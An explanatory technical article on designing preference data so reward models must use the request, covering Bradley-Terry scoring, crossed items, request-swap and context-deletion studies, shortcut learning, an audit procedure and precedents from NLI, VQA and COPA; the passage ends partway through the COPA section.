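# Designing preference collection so that the winning response depends on the request

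## What makes a preference comparison depend on the request?

A reward model takes a request and a response and gives the response a numerical score. Developers of AI chatbots train reward models on judgements of which of two responses is better, and use the scores to improve the chatbot. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps: training a language model that can follow users' questions, collecting preference data and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model against the reward model's scores.

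Each comparison in a preference dataset consists of a request, two responses and a label marking the better response. The request, which papers usually call the prompt, is what the user asks together with any context supplied. People judge a response by how well it answers the request, so a good reward model should often score the same response differently under different requests. Whether training produces such a model depends partly on which comparisons the developers collect.

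### From comparisons to scores

In the interface Anthropic built for its early work on Claude, an annotator talks with the model and chooses between two replies. Consumer products gather similar data from users, as when ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better. Annotators often also rate how strongly they prefer a reply, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without ties. Lambert reports that Anthropic and others still reduced these ratings to a binary label for training. Some teams instead rate each response separately and pair the best-rated one with a lower-rated one. Language models now supply many of the judgements, partly because human ones are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller six-week contract with a data vendor at about $500,000.

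A preference label shows only that the winner beat the response next to it, and both may be wrong. Annotators also work under time pressure and have their own habits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that they may favour a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer. An annotator can see how long or confident a response is without knowing the request.

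To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired contests that also serves to rank sports teams. Each contestant has a hidden strength, and the probability that one beats another depends on the difference between their strengths. In reward modelling, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, set out, the contestant is a request together with a response, and both contestants share the same request. Writing r(x, A) for the score of response A under request x:

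P(A beats B under x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 between the scores means a 50% chance that A wins, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The scorer itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to reduce the average, over all comparisons, of the loss

loss = −ln σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

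The loss is ln 2, or 0.693, when the two responses have equal scores. It falls to 0.313 if the winning response scores 1 higher than the other, and rises to 1.313 if it scores 1 lower.

The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding the same constant to both changes nothing, and the constant can differ between requests because both responses in a comparison answer the same request. If a response to one request scores 4 and a response to another scores 2, the scores therefore do not show which response is better. Comparisons across requests, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) investigates, would make this constant matter, but ordinary collection does not include them. Scores are meaningful within one request, where *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) states that the raters behind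 the data would more probably prefer the higher-scoring response.

Developers use a reward model's scores in two main ways. One is best-of-N selection, which generates several responses to a request and keeps the one with the highest score. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) did this with eight responses to each of 1,000 requests held out of training. The other is further training, in which the language model learns to produce responses that score well. Both apply the reward model to requests and responses outside its training data, and both favor responses with whatever features raise the score.

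### Why ordinary comparisons leave the request's role open

Training may not teach the model to use the request, even though the request is in the formula. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. There are vastly more possible responses than any dataset can hold, so each pair of responses typically appears only once, under a single request. The loss falls whenever the reward gap between the two responses widens in favor of the preferred one, and the model can widen that gap without using the request.

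A response-only scorer receives the response but not the request. If it is trained on 100,000 comparisons between 200,000 distinct responses, it can give every winner a high score and every loser a low one, because no response appears twice and so no two comparisons conflict. Its loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero. The same effect occurs in tournaments. Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that the standard model gives an infinite estimated strength to a player who wins every match. In ordinary preference data, every winning response has likewise won the only comparison it appears in.

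A real reward model computes scores from features of the text rather than keeping a separate strength for each response. Developers commonly train it on the data only once, which limits memorising, but it can learn features that recur across many pairs. Some of these, such as accuracy, make a response good under almost any request. Others, such as length, are shortcuts that predict the label in the collected data without being the reason for it. Others reflect how well the response fits the particular request. Learning any of these features lowers the loss, and where they favour the same response, the comparison does not steer training towards one over another.

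Mao and colleagues treat the score as the sum of a prompt-free reward, which stays the same whatever the request, and a prompt-related reward, which changes with it. Ordinary comparisons constrain the sum but do little to determine the split, so a reward model can neglect the request, often without penalty. Trained reward models do not necessarily do so, because they start from language models that already relate questions to answers, and some labels, such as those on answers to mathematics problems, are hard to predict on new data without the question. The next section examines the evidence on how much they use the request in practice.

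### The crossed item

A crossed item makes the preference depend on the request. It pairs the same two responses with two requests, and each response wins under one of the requests.

Take two explanations of how vaccines work. Response A is plain: a vaccine shows your body a harmless piece of a germ, so that your body can practise fighting it. Response B is technical, and covers antigen presentation, clonal expansion and memory lymphocytes. Both are accurate. Request x1 asks for an explanation for a seven-year-old, and request x2 asks for one for immunology students. A wins under x1 and B wins under x2. A reward model that uses the request might produce these (invented) scores:

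| Request | A, plain | B, technical | Gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, seven-year-old | 2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| x2, immunology students | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

Both comparisons come out right. The loss is 0.127 for the child's request and 0.313 for the students', an average of 0.220.

A response-only scorer gives A one score and B one score, so the gap d between them is the same in both rows. If d is positive, the scorer ranks A first for both the child and the students, which is correct only for the child. If d is negative, it ranks B first for both, which is correct only for the students. If d is zero, it ranks neither first. More training or a larger model can't make a response-only scorer get both comparisons right.

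The loss behaves in the same way. With gap d the scorer incurs ln(1 + e^(−d)) under x1 and ln(1 + e^d) under x2. The second quantity is larger than the first by exactly d, so the average over the crossed item is

average loss = ln(1 + e^(−d)) + d/2

This curve is symmetric around d = 0 and has its lowest point there, at ln 2 = 0.693. Confidence in either direction makes things worse:

| Gap d | Loss if only x1 is in the data | Average loss over the crossed item |
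|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.813 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 1.549 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 2.507 |

The middle column shows the ordinary situation, where a scorer that never receives the request steadily lowers its loss by giving plain explanations a higher probability of winning. In the right-hand column, doing this raises the loss, and only a model whose score gap between the two responses changes with the request can get below 0.693.

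*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 paired examples in which the preferred response depends on added context. In one example, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, the other covers economics, and the context is either a nutrition class or a business competition. Removing the context leaves the same prompt for both halves of a pair, so it amounts to a response-only test. Under this condition, nine models agreed with the test set's labels between 49.4% and 52.3% of the time, which is about chance. In a small check, people who had the context agreed with the labels at least 95% of the time, so the labels were not noise.

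Attaching context to a comparison does not ensure that the winning response depends on it. The same nine models also judged Preference Bench, an existing dataset whose comparisons come with explicit criteria. They agreed with 80% to 95% of the labels without seeing the criteria, and adding them raised no model's agreement by more than about two percentage points, so the labels hardly depended on the criteria.

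The design also works with more than two responses. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, start with four responses in different styles and write a request to suit each one. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants precise legal wording, while a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A scorer that uses only the response ranks the same response first under all four requests, so it is right for one request in four. On the pairwise comparisons, it is right half the time. *PairPref* (2026) keeps the user's question fixed and changes only the surrounding situation, so that a preference the user expressed earlier should guide the choice among four replies in one case but not in the other.

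### Measuring how far the request moves the preference

Accuracy on a crossed item is coarse, since it registers only which response came first. A finer measure uses all four scores:

interaction = [r(x1, A) − r(x1, B)] − [r(x2, A) − r(x2, B)]

Each bracket is A's lead over B under one request, and the interaction is how much that lead changes when the request changes. In the vaccine example, the reward model's interaction is 2 − (−1) = 3. A response-only scorer gives A the same lead, d, under both requests, so its interaction is d − d = 0.

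Now suppose that training has also left the reward model with a constant preference for technical prose, which adds 4 points to B's score under every request. B's scores rise to 4.0 and 5.5, and A's leads become −2 and −5. The interaction is still −2 − (−5) = 3, because the bonus lowers both leads by the same amount and subtracting one from the other removes it. A term that depends only on the request, such as generous scoring of everything written for children, cancels earlier, when B's score is subtracted from A's to get each lead. The interaction keeps only the part of the score that depends on the combination of request and response. The name comes from statistics. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* defines an interaction in clinical trials as the difference between a treatment's effects in different subgroups of patients. Here the subgroups are requests, and the effect is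 that of giving A instead of B.

The interaction alone doesn't show whether a model ranks the responses correctly. The biased model has the same interaction as the unbiased one, but it ranks B first under both requests, which is wrong for the seven-year-old. Let m be the average of the two leads and I the interaction. The leads are then m + I/2 under x1 and m − I/2 under x2, so both comparisons are correct exactly when m lies between −I/2 and I/2. Here I/2 is 1.5 for both models. The unbiased model's m of 0.5 is within that range, but the bonus lowers m to −3.5, which is well outside it.

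m is the prompt-free part of A's lead over B. Mao and colleagues define it as the number that, when subtracted from the model's lead for A, gives each response a 50% chance of winning on average over the requests that might go with the pair. For two equally likely requests, m is the average of the two leads. Training on a crossed item pushes the interaction up and pushes m towards zero, where the average loss is lowest for any given interaction. An ordinary comparison rewards a larger lead whether it comes from m or from the interaction.

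A gap in Bradley-Terry scores is a log-odds, so the interaction is a difference in log-odds, and interactions of the same size can correspond to very different changes in probability. If A leads by 5 under one request and by 3 under the other, the interaction is 2, but A's chance of winning falls only from 99% to 95%. Leads of 1 and −1 also give an interaction of 2, but A's chance falls from 73% to 27%. Medical statisticians face the same difficulty with yes-or-no outcomes, for which they use several measures of effect. Anyone reporting interactions for a reward model should also report its accuracy on both halves of the item.

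### When the request decides, and when it does not

Writing a second request for an existing pair of responses does not guarantee a crossed item. Only one of the three possible outcomes rules out the response-only scorer.

The request may decide which response wins, as with the child and the immunology students. Trial statisticians call this a qualitative interaction. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes it as a case where one treatment is superior for one subgroup of patients and the alternative is superior for the rest.

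The request may change how much better one response is without changing which one wins. If x2 came from a class of fourteen-year-olds, the plain explanation might still win, but by a smaller margin. Similarly, tamoxifen helps patients with both oestrogen-receptor-positive and receptor-negative early breast cancer, but it helps the first group more. The request and response do interact in this case, but the label is the same under both requests, so a scorer that sees only the responses gets both comparisons right. A binary label doesn't record the margin, which would show up only if several annotators judged the pair and their votes split differently under the two requests.

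It is easy to accidentally produce pairs that seem to depend on the request but have the same winner either way. Lambert describes a common way of generating preference data automatically, which is to ask a model for, say, a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", ask again without that condition, and label the poem that meets the condition as the winner under the stricter request. In Lambert's example, the poem written without the condition was also the weaker poem, so the other one would probably win under either request.

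Finally, one response may be better under any plausible request. Suppose the technical explanation is replaced with response C, which is as plain as A but claims that a vaccine works by giving you the full disease. A beats C for both the child and the students, although it suits the students badly. A response-only scorer is right to prefer A here because A wins whichever of them asked. Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is meant to hold in all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. Preferring A to C is close to basic, but a teacher collecting common misconceptions to correct in class would want C, so the definition needs the word "plausible". Deciding which requests count as plausible is a judgement about what users actually ask for.

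Pitis and colleagues think that many, perhaps most, comparisons call for non-basic judgements. The better answer to a technical question may depend on the user's education, and the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They cite examples and low agreement between annotators, around 65% in some studies, but do not count how often a reasonable change of context would reverse a label. If they are right, many ordinary comparisons are one half of a crossed item whose other request nobody has written. The remaining comparisons are still needed, because in a dataset made up entirely of crossed items every response would win exactly as often as it lost, and a reward model could not learn from it to score A above C.

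## How much do reward models use the request?

The most direct test is to keep two responses fixed, change the request, and check whether the gap between their reward model scores changes. Mao and colleagues ran this request-swap test on QRM-Llama3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reward model. They took comparisons from two of its training datasets, replaced each request with others drawn at random from the same dataset, and recalculated the winner's lead over the loser. The leads stayed centred near their original values.

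This result is odd because a reward model should judge how well a response answers a request. Suppose a user asks for a banana bread recipe, and the better of two recipes scores 3 points higher. If the request is replaced with a question about tenancy law, both recipes are useless and the lead should shrink towards zero. On average, the leads in the experiment did not shrink, which suggests they came mostly from the responses themselves.

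However, this result comes from one model, tested on comparisons from its own training data. Training widens the lead on those comparisons using whatever features are available, so the result may differ on new comparisons. An average can also hide that some leads grew while others shrank. Mao and colleagues plot the spread of the leads as well as the mean, but do not report how often the winner changed.

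### Splitting a lead into two parts

Mao and colleagues also estimate the prompt-free part of each lead, which is the number you would subtract from A's lead under every request to bring A's average chance of winning to 50%.

Score levels are not comparable between requests, so the simpler method of averaging each response's score over many requests fails. In Mao and colleagues' example, one response scores a million under one request in a thousand and zero under the rest. Its rival scores zero under that request and 1 under all the others. The first response averages 1,000 and the rival 0.999, yet the rival wins under 999 requests out of 1,000. Averaging the chances of winning avoids the problem, because a chance can't exceed 100% however large the lead in score.

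Subtracting a larger number from A's lead always lowers A's average chance of winning, so only one number brings that chance to exactly 50%, and a binary search can find it. In an invented pair, A leads by 4 under its own request and by 1 under each of three others, with all four requests weighted equally. If scores always lie between −5 and 5, A's lead is always between −10 and 10, so the number must be in that range too.

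1. Try the midpoint, 0. A's average chance is 79%, which is too high, so the answer is between 0 and 10.
2. Try 5. The chance is 8%, which is too low, so the answer is between 0 and 5.
3. Try 2.5. The chance is 34%, so the answer is between 0 and 2.5.
4. Try 1.25. The chance is 56%, so the answer is between 1.25 and 2.5.

Further halving converges to 1.57. So 1.57 of A's lead of 4 under its own request is prompt-free, and the other 2.43 is prompt-related. The search only needs extra scores from the same model.

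The size of the prompt-free part depends on how much weight each request gets. Ideally, the weight reflects how likely the request was to produce these two responses. Mao and colleagues can calculate this when they have access to the language model that wrote the responses. Otherwise, they give the original request a fixed weight and split the rest equally among the others. In the example above, raising the original request's weight from 25% to 70% increases the prompt-free part from 1.57 to 3.27, even though the scores stay the same. At 100%, the whole lead counts as prompt-free. Saying that some percentage of a model's reward is prompt-free would therefore mean little without giving the weights.

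The split detects a known shortcut, rewarding length. Mao and colleagues built a dataset from Reddit comparisons in which the longer response won 80% of the time. During ordinary training, the prompt-free part of the winner's lead rose quickly in comparisons the longer response had won and fell in those the shorter one had won. This is the expected pattern if the model was learning to reward length. They warn that a real reward model's score may not be a simple sum of two parts, so they do not use the prompt-related part by itself as a score.

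### Cutting away the context

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. The context in this dataset includes the user's latest message and the earlier turns of the conversation. They deleted more and more of this context from the validation comparisons, rather than replacing it, and measured how often the model still preferred the labelled winner.

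| Context removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. With 97% of the context gone, the model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing.

Dou and colleagues deleted context from the start, so the end, which contains the user's latest message, survived longest. They also found that in HH-RLHF, the passages relevant to judging the response tend to be near the end. In a 300-word conversation, the last 10% is 30 words, which is enough for a complete question. The result is therefore better evidence that the model can judge responses without the earlier conversation than that it can judge them without the request. Removing the next 7% of the context reduced accuracy almost twice as much as removing the first 90%, perhaps because the deletions had begun to reach the latest message. Deleting from the end instead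 would test this.

Dou and colleagues also measured attention, the weights with which a language model draws on earlier text. They found that the final token, from which the model computes the score, gave the context little attention. But the response didn't get much more, and most of the attention went to two formatting markers, one at the start of the text and one at the end of the context. Depending on the layer, the context received 5% to 22% of the total and the response received 6% to 20%. These weights also don't measure the request's indirect influence. The response comes after the request, so the model can carry information from the request into its representation of the response before the final token draws on either.

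One example of the problem is a conversation edited so that a good response no longer suits it. The reward model scored the response 2.87 before the edit and 2.95 after it. These scores alone don't show whether the model's preference changed, because scores under different requests are not comparable. Checking that would also require a second response's scores before and after the edit.

### When both scores move together

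Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) provide contrary evidence in *Poolwise*. They study how well reward models select good responses from a pool that covers many requests, and they also rescore responses after replacing the original request with several kinds of substitute. Their main tests use six reward models with seven or eight billion parameters and 378 requests from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of four responses to each request.

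Across requests, the correlation between a model's average score over the four responses and the average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the model. When every request was replaced with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The responses were the same in both conditions, so the models' original scores must have reflected information from the requests.

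On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, swapping in a random, unrelated request lowered a response's score by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the model. A response scored higher under its own request than under any of four random substitutes 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

But these results do not show which response wins. Suppose the two banana bread recipes score 3 and 1 under the original request. Under the question about tenancy law, the model might score both 4 points lower for being off topic, leaving −1 and −3. Both scores have changed, but the first recipe still leads by 2. The 4 points are an example of the constant that cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula.

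A shared shift matters to a developer who keeps the top 30% of responses from a pool covering many requests, which is the use Modrzejewski and Radzikowski have in mind. It doesn't affect best-of-N selection or accuracy on ordinary comparisons. A reward model could reliably detect that a response belongs to another question and still choose between two on-topic responses by their length.

Shared shifts may also explain why two experiments seem to conflict. Dou and colleagues found that deleting early context hardly affected accuracy. But when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave 17 models only the last user message of multi-turn conversations, the final response's score moved by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations on average. Accuracy can stay nearly the same despite such changes if the two responses' scores move together.

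Another of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's measurements does relate to which response wins. Among responses to the same request, they estimated how steeply a model's score rises with the human rating, in standard deviations of score per standard deviation of rating. Adding the same amount to every response's score doesn't change this slope. The table gives the slopes on HelpSteer when responses are scored under their own request, under the fixed instruction, and under the four other requests with the most similar wording.

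| Reward model | Own request | Fixed instruction | Similar requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| Tulu-3 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| ArmoRM | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| URM | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| DPA-Mistral | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Every model lost at least half its slope, and in three of them the slope disappeared or reversed. The models' preferences among these responses therefore depended substantially on the request. The reversals may have happened because good responses are more specific to their own request, so they look further off topic than vague ones when the request changes.

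The models differ, though. Under similar requests on HelpSteer2, Tulu-3's slope fell from 0.30 to 0.21, while Skywork-Llama-3.1's fell from 0.46 to 0.03. ArmoRM and DPA-Mistral kept positive slopes on HelpSteer, but their developers had used HelpSteer in training, so those slopes may partly reflect memorization of the responses. The difference from Mao and colleagues' result may also come from the choice of model, or from their use of training comparisons. Neither result can be assumed to hold for reward models in general.

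Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested two general-purpose models as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, averaging ten ratings of each response. They report the share of the variation in scores that lay between requests rather than among responses to the same request. On HelpSteer, replacing the requests with the fixed instruction barely changed this share, from 0.60 to 0.61 for Sonnet and from 0.55 to 0.61 for Haiku. The judges may still have used the requests when they had them, because four answers to one question share a topic and often a level of difficulty, so their scores can cluster even when the judge never sees the question. The share also doesn't show whether the request affects a judge's choice between two responses.

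### Shortcuts that collection leaves behind

To the extent that a reward model predicts labels without the request, it must be relying on something else in the data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for what that is. They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset, with each comparison included in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. A comparison's memorisation score was the average probability that the models gave to its labelled winner when it was in training, minus the average when it was held out. A comparison that got 95% in training and 40% when held out would score 0.55, and the models would be getting it right only because they had seen it. Each person's comparisons were either all in training or all held out, so the models could not learn someone's tastes from training comparisons and apply them to held-out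 ones.

Next, they measured 84 features of every response, including its length, politeness and whether it complied with the request, and added the datasets' information about users and models. They fitted a second model to predict how well the reward models would do on each comparison, using the differences between the two responses and the added information. On held-out comparisons, these features explained 52% of the variation in the reward models' performance in one dataset and 38% in the other.

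The first dataset, PRISM, has about 58,000 comparisons from 1,400 people, with responses from 21 chatbots. Here the strongest predictor was which chatbot wrote each response. The reward models weren't given the chatbots' names, but they could recognise each chatbot's style and had learned which ones people tended to like. They did much worse on held-out comparisons where a less popular chatbot gave the better answer.

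In the second dataset, COMMUNITY, all the responses in a comparison came from the same model, so this shortcut was unavailable, but another appeared. The reward models did much worse on held-out comparisons from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave aimed at less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or the topics they discussed. They conclude that the models had memorised something about the group through its requests and preferences. If so, a reward model can use the request and still rely on a shortcut.

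In both datasets, the models readily learned that longer and more compliant responses usually win, applied this too broadly to new comparisons, and memorised the exceptions in the training data. In PRISM, the comparisons with the highest memorisation scores were typically ones where the person had chosen a brief response, sometimes a single word. The request might explain some of these choices, for example if the user had wanted a quick yes or no, but a model that memorises the comparison does not learn how the request affected the choice.

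Verhoeven and colleagues also found that, in PRISM, the models did better on training comparisons when the person preferred the winner more strongly, but the strength of the preference made little difference on held-out comparisons. The models were widening their leads on easy training comparisons without getting much better at similar new ones. Leads on training comparisons, like those Mao and colleagues tested in the first request swap, may therefore depend more on the particular responses than leads on new comparisons do.

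These are associations, and Verhoeven and colleagues did not alter the features to see whether the scores changed. Their reward models had only one billion parameters, although a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Still, the difference between the two datasets shows how much the collection method matters. Taking both responses from one chatbot prevents a reward model from using the chatbot's identity as a shortcut, but the model can still use length or any other difference between the responses.

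### An audit a team can run

A team can check its own data and reward model with three tests on held-out comparisons. As in Verhoeven and colleagues' experiment, no annotator should have comparisons in both the training and held-out sets. The text must also be in exactly the format the reward model requires. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the marker at the end of the text, the penalty for a random request shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use such a marker. A formatting error could therefore make a model seem not to use the request.

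One way to measure how much a reward model uses the request is to train a **response-only scorer** from the same base model on the same comparisons, with the requests deleted from both training and test data, and compare its accuracy with the full model's. If the full model gets 72% and the response-only scorer gets 69%, seeing the request added only three points of accuracy on this data. This test is the counterpart of the hypothesis-only baseline in earlier language research, which the next section describes. Deleting requests only at test time takes less compute, but it can understate how well the responses alone predict the winner, because the model wasn't trained to work without requests.

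This test mainly measures the data. Two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways, so a small difference in accuracy between the full model and the response-only scorer does not prove that the full model ignores requests. It also does not prove that requests are irrelevant to quality, because responses often reveal what the user asked. For example, an answer that begins "To convert 30 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit" nearly restates the question, and a response-only scorer can check the arithmetic. The comparisons that only the full model gets right are worth reading, because the request will have decided the label in some of them.

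**Swapping the request** tests whether a reward model's preference depends on it. The team scores both responses under their own request, several unrelated requests and several similar ones, giving both responses the same substitute each time. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used four random requests and the four nearest by shared vocabulary or by sentence embedding (a numerical summary of meaning), leaving out requests from the same conversation. They also tried random requests within 10% of the original's length, to guard against a reaction to length alone. The team records how much the lead changes and how often the winner changes, because a fall in the individual scores may only mean that both fell by the same amount.

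If the lead stays the same under unrelated requests, the model's preference on that pair comes mainly from the responses. If the lead changes, the model is using the request, but perhaps only to detect that one response is more obviously off topic. Similar requests are a harder test. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski changed a question's subject, the response scored higher under the original question 97% to 99% of the time. When they replaced the question with a narrower part of it, the figure fell to between 69% and 79%. These results are for single responses, so a team would need to calculate the equivalent for leads.

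To check for sensitivity to wording, one can repeat the measurement with a few paraphrases of each request. The lead should barely change. If similar requests change the winner in 12% of comparisons and paraphrases change it in 10%, most of the apparent use of the request could be sensitivity to wording. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests on seven reward models, differences between three paraphrases accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variance in scores. A model that ignores the request would get 0%, the best possible result, so this check is informative only alongside the swap.

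The paraphrases need checking. A second language model judged that 90% of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's paraphrases preserved the task. About a tenth of the requests had no valid paraphrase. Their median length was 113 words, compared with 40 for the rest, so the control provides less evidence about long requests.

None of the three tests shows whether a change in preference is correct, because the labels apply only to the original requests. If the winner changes when a nurse's request replaces a patient's, the model may be responding to their different needs or to a cue like the one from the recruitment wave. To find out which, people have to judge the same two responses under the new request. If their choice also changes, the team has a crossed item.

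## How did earlier research stop models from ignoring half of the input?

Language researchers documented this problem in 2018 in a task called natural language inference. Each example has a premise sentence, a hypothesis sentence and a label for how the two relate. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" if it does neither. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" follows from it and "The pets are sitting on a couch" conflicts with it. Neither hypothesis has a correct label without the premise, so a model that receives only hypotheses should do no better than always choosing the most common label.

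### How the hypotheses gave the label away

In SNLI, a dataset of more than 550,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, always choosing the most common label is right 34.3% of the time. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the words and two-word phrases in the hypotheses, and it got 67.0% of the test examples right. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% with a neural network that also used only the hypotheses.

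The cause was the way people wrote the hypotheses. SNLI's developers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one definitely not true. The workers found shortcuts. To contradict a caption, they often negated it or said the person in it was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. Poliak and colleagues found that all 52 uses of "Nobody" and 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping" were in contradictions. For a neutral sentence, workers often added a reason or purpose, which made it longer. For an entailed one, they removed detail, for example by changing a dog to an animal. The example in the instructions contained several of these patterns, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers copied it.

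Poliak and colleagues compared ten datasets made in different ways. In the two where people wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label, a model given only the hypothesis beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label by about 35 and 20 percentage points. In three of the five where people only judged existing pairs, it did no better than that baseline. But the model also beat the baseline by 21 points on a dataset generated automatically from older annotations. It had learned, for instance, that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, which is knowledge about the world rather than a writing habit.

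Preference data run the same risk whenever someone writes a response that is meant to lose. Having a language model write the text does not remove the risk. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses got 72% right on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

Deleting the easy examples can create new shortcuts. If a developer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes evidence for the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggested balancing such features across the labels. The designs below do this by giving the same text more than one correct label.

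### When a model can guess the missing half

Newer models still do well on some tests with part of the input missing, but not always through shallow shortcuts. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave models the answer choices of multiple-choice questions without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. The written reasoning of three other models showed a mixture of methods. Asked to choose between a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini wrongly chose the bottle. In other cases the models guessed the question from the choices. When they then answered correctly, their guess matched the real ARC question 83%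 of the time.

Responses can reveal the request in the same way, but this doesn't help a response-only scorer on a crossed item. Both requests come with the same responses, so the responses can't indicate which request applies.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate what a model already knows from what it learns from a dataset. They gave a text-only model questions about images, before and after training it on the other questions in the same test. On VSI-Bench, which generates its questions from templates, training raised the model's score from 24.7% to 42.7%. The model could learn, for example, that the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. On the multiple-choice part of MMMU, a test of specialist knowledge, training made almost no difference, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of those questions correctly without the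 images. Prior knowledge probably explains most of that success. The equivalent test for a reward model would compare a scorer that sees only the response before and after training on the preference data.

Repeating the test helps rule out luck. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, withheld the images and other media from GPT-6 Astra on all 522 tasks. The model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but passed only four in all three.

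### A second image for the same question

Visual question answering had a similar problem. A model receives an image and a question about it. People had written the questions while looking at the images, so they asked about a clock tower mostly when the image contained one. In the original VQA dataset, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, kept each question and looked for a second image that changed its answer:

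1. A neural network found the 24 images most similar to the original.
2. A crowd worker saw these images, the question and its original answer, and picked an image for which the question made sense but had a different answer.
3. Ten other workers answered the question for the new image, and their most common answer became its label.

Workers could also reject all 24 images, and did so for 22% of questions. Sometimes no image showed what the question asked about, and sometimes the answer was nearly always the same, as with the colour of a banana. In about 9% of cases, the ten new answers produced the original label again, so both images in the pair had the same label.

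As with a crossed item, a model that sees only the question can get at most one half of a complete pair right, so its accuracy on such pairs cannot exceed 50%. The model can still do much better than random guessing when a question has many possible answers.

The table shows accuracy for a question-only model and for MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA challenge.

| Training data | Test data | Question only | MCB |
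|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2% | 60.4% |
| Original | Balanced | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| Balanced, original size | Balanced | 41.5% | 56.1% |
| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 43.0% | 59.1% |

Training on balanced data made models rely more on the image, but most of the problem remained. Seeing the image raised accuracy by about 12 points after training on the original data, nearly 15 after training on balanced data of the same size, and 16 after training on the full balanced set. Another model answered correctly for both images in a pair 13.5% of the time after training on the original data and 17.7% after training on balanced data. The share of pairs where it gave the same answer to both images fell from 60% to 49%.

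The balancing was also incomplete. With complete pairs, a model that saw only the question could score no more than 50% on yes-or-no questions, but one scored 67% in a later test on the balanced data. The questions without a second image and the pairs with the same answer for both images probably explain part of the difference.

For preferences, the two responses would replace the question, the request would replace the image, and the winning response would replace the answer. An annotator would see the two responses, which of them currently wins, and 24 similar requests, then pick a request under which the other response wins. More than 22% of comparisons might fail, because a detailed answer to one request often makes little sense under any other existing request. Writing a new request instead of choosing an existing one avoids this problem.

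### A new premise for the same two answers

*When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) introduced Balanced COPA, the closest precedent for a crossed item. COPA tests everyday reasoning about cause and effect. Each item has a premise and two alternatives, and the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect. The premise corresponds to the request, and the alternatives correspond to the responses. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, got 59.6% right when trained on the alternatives without the premises, compared with 50% for guessing.

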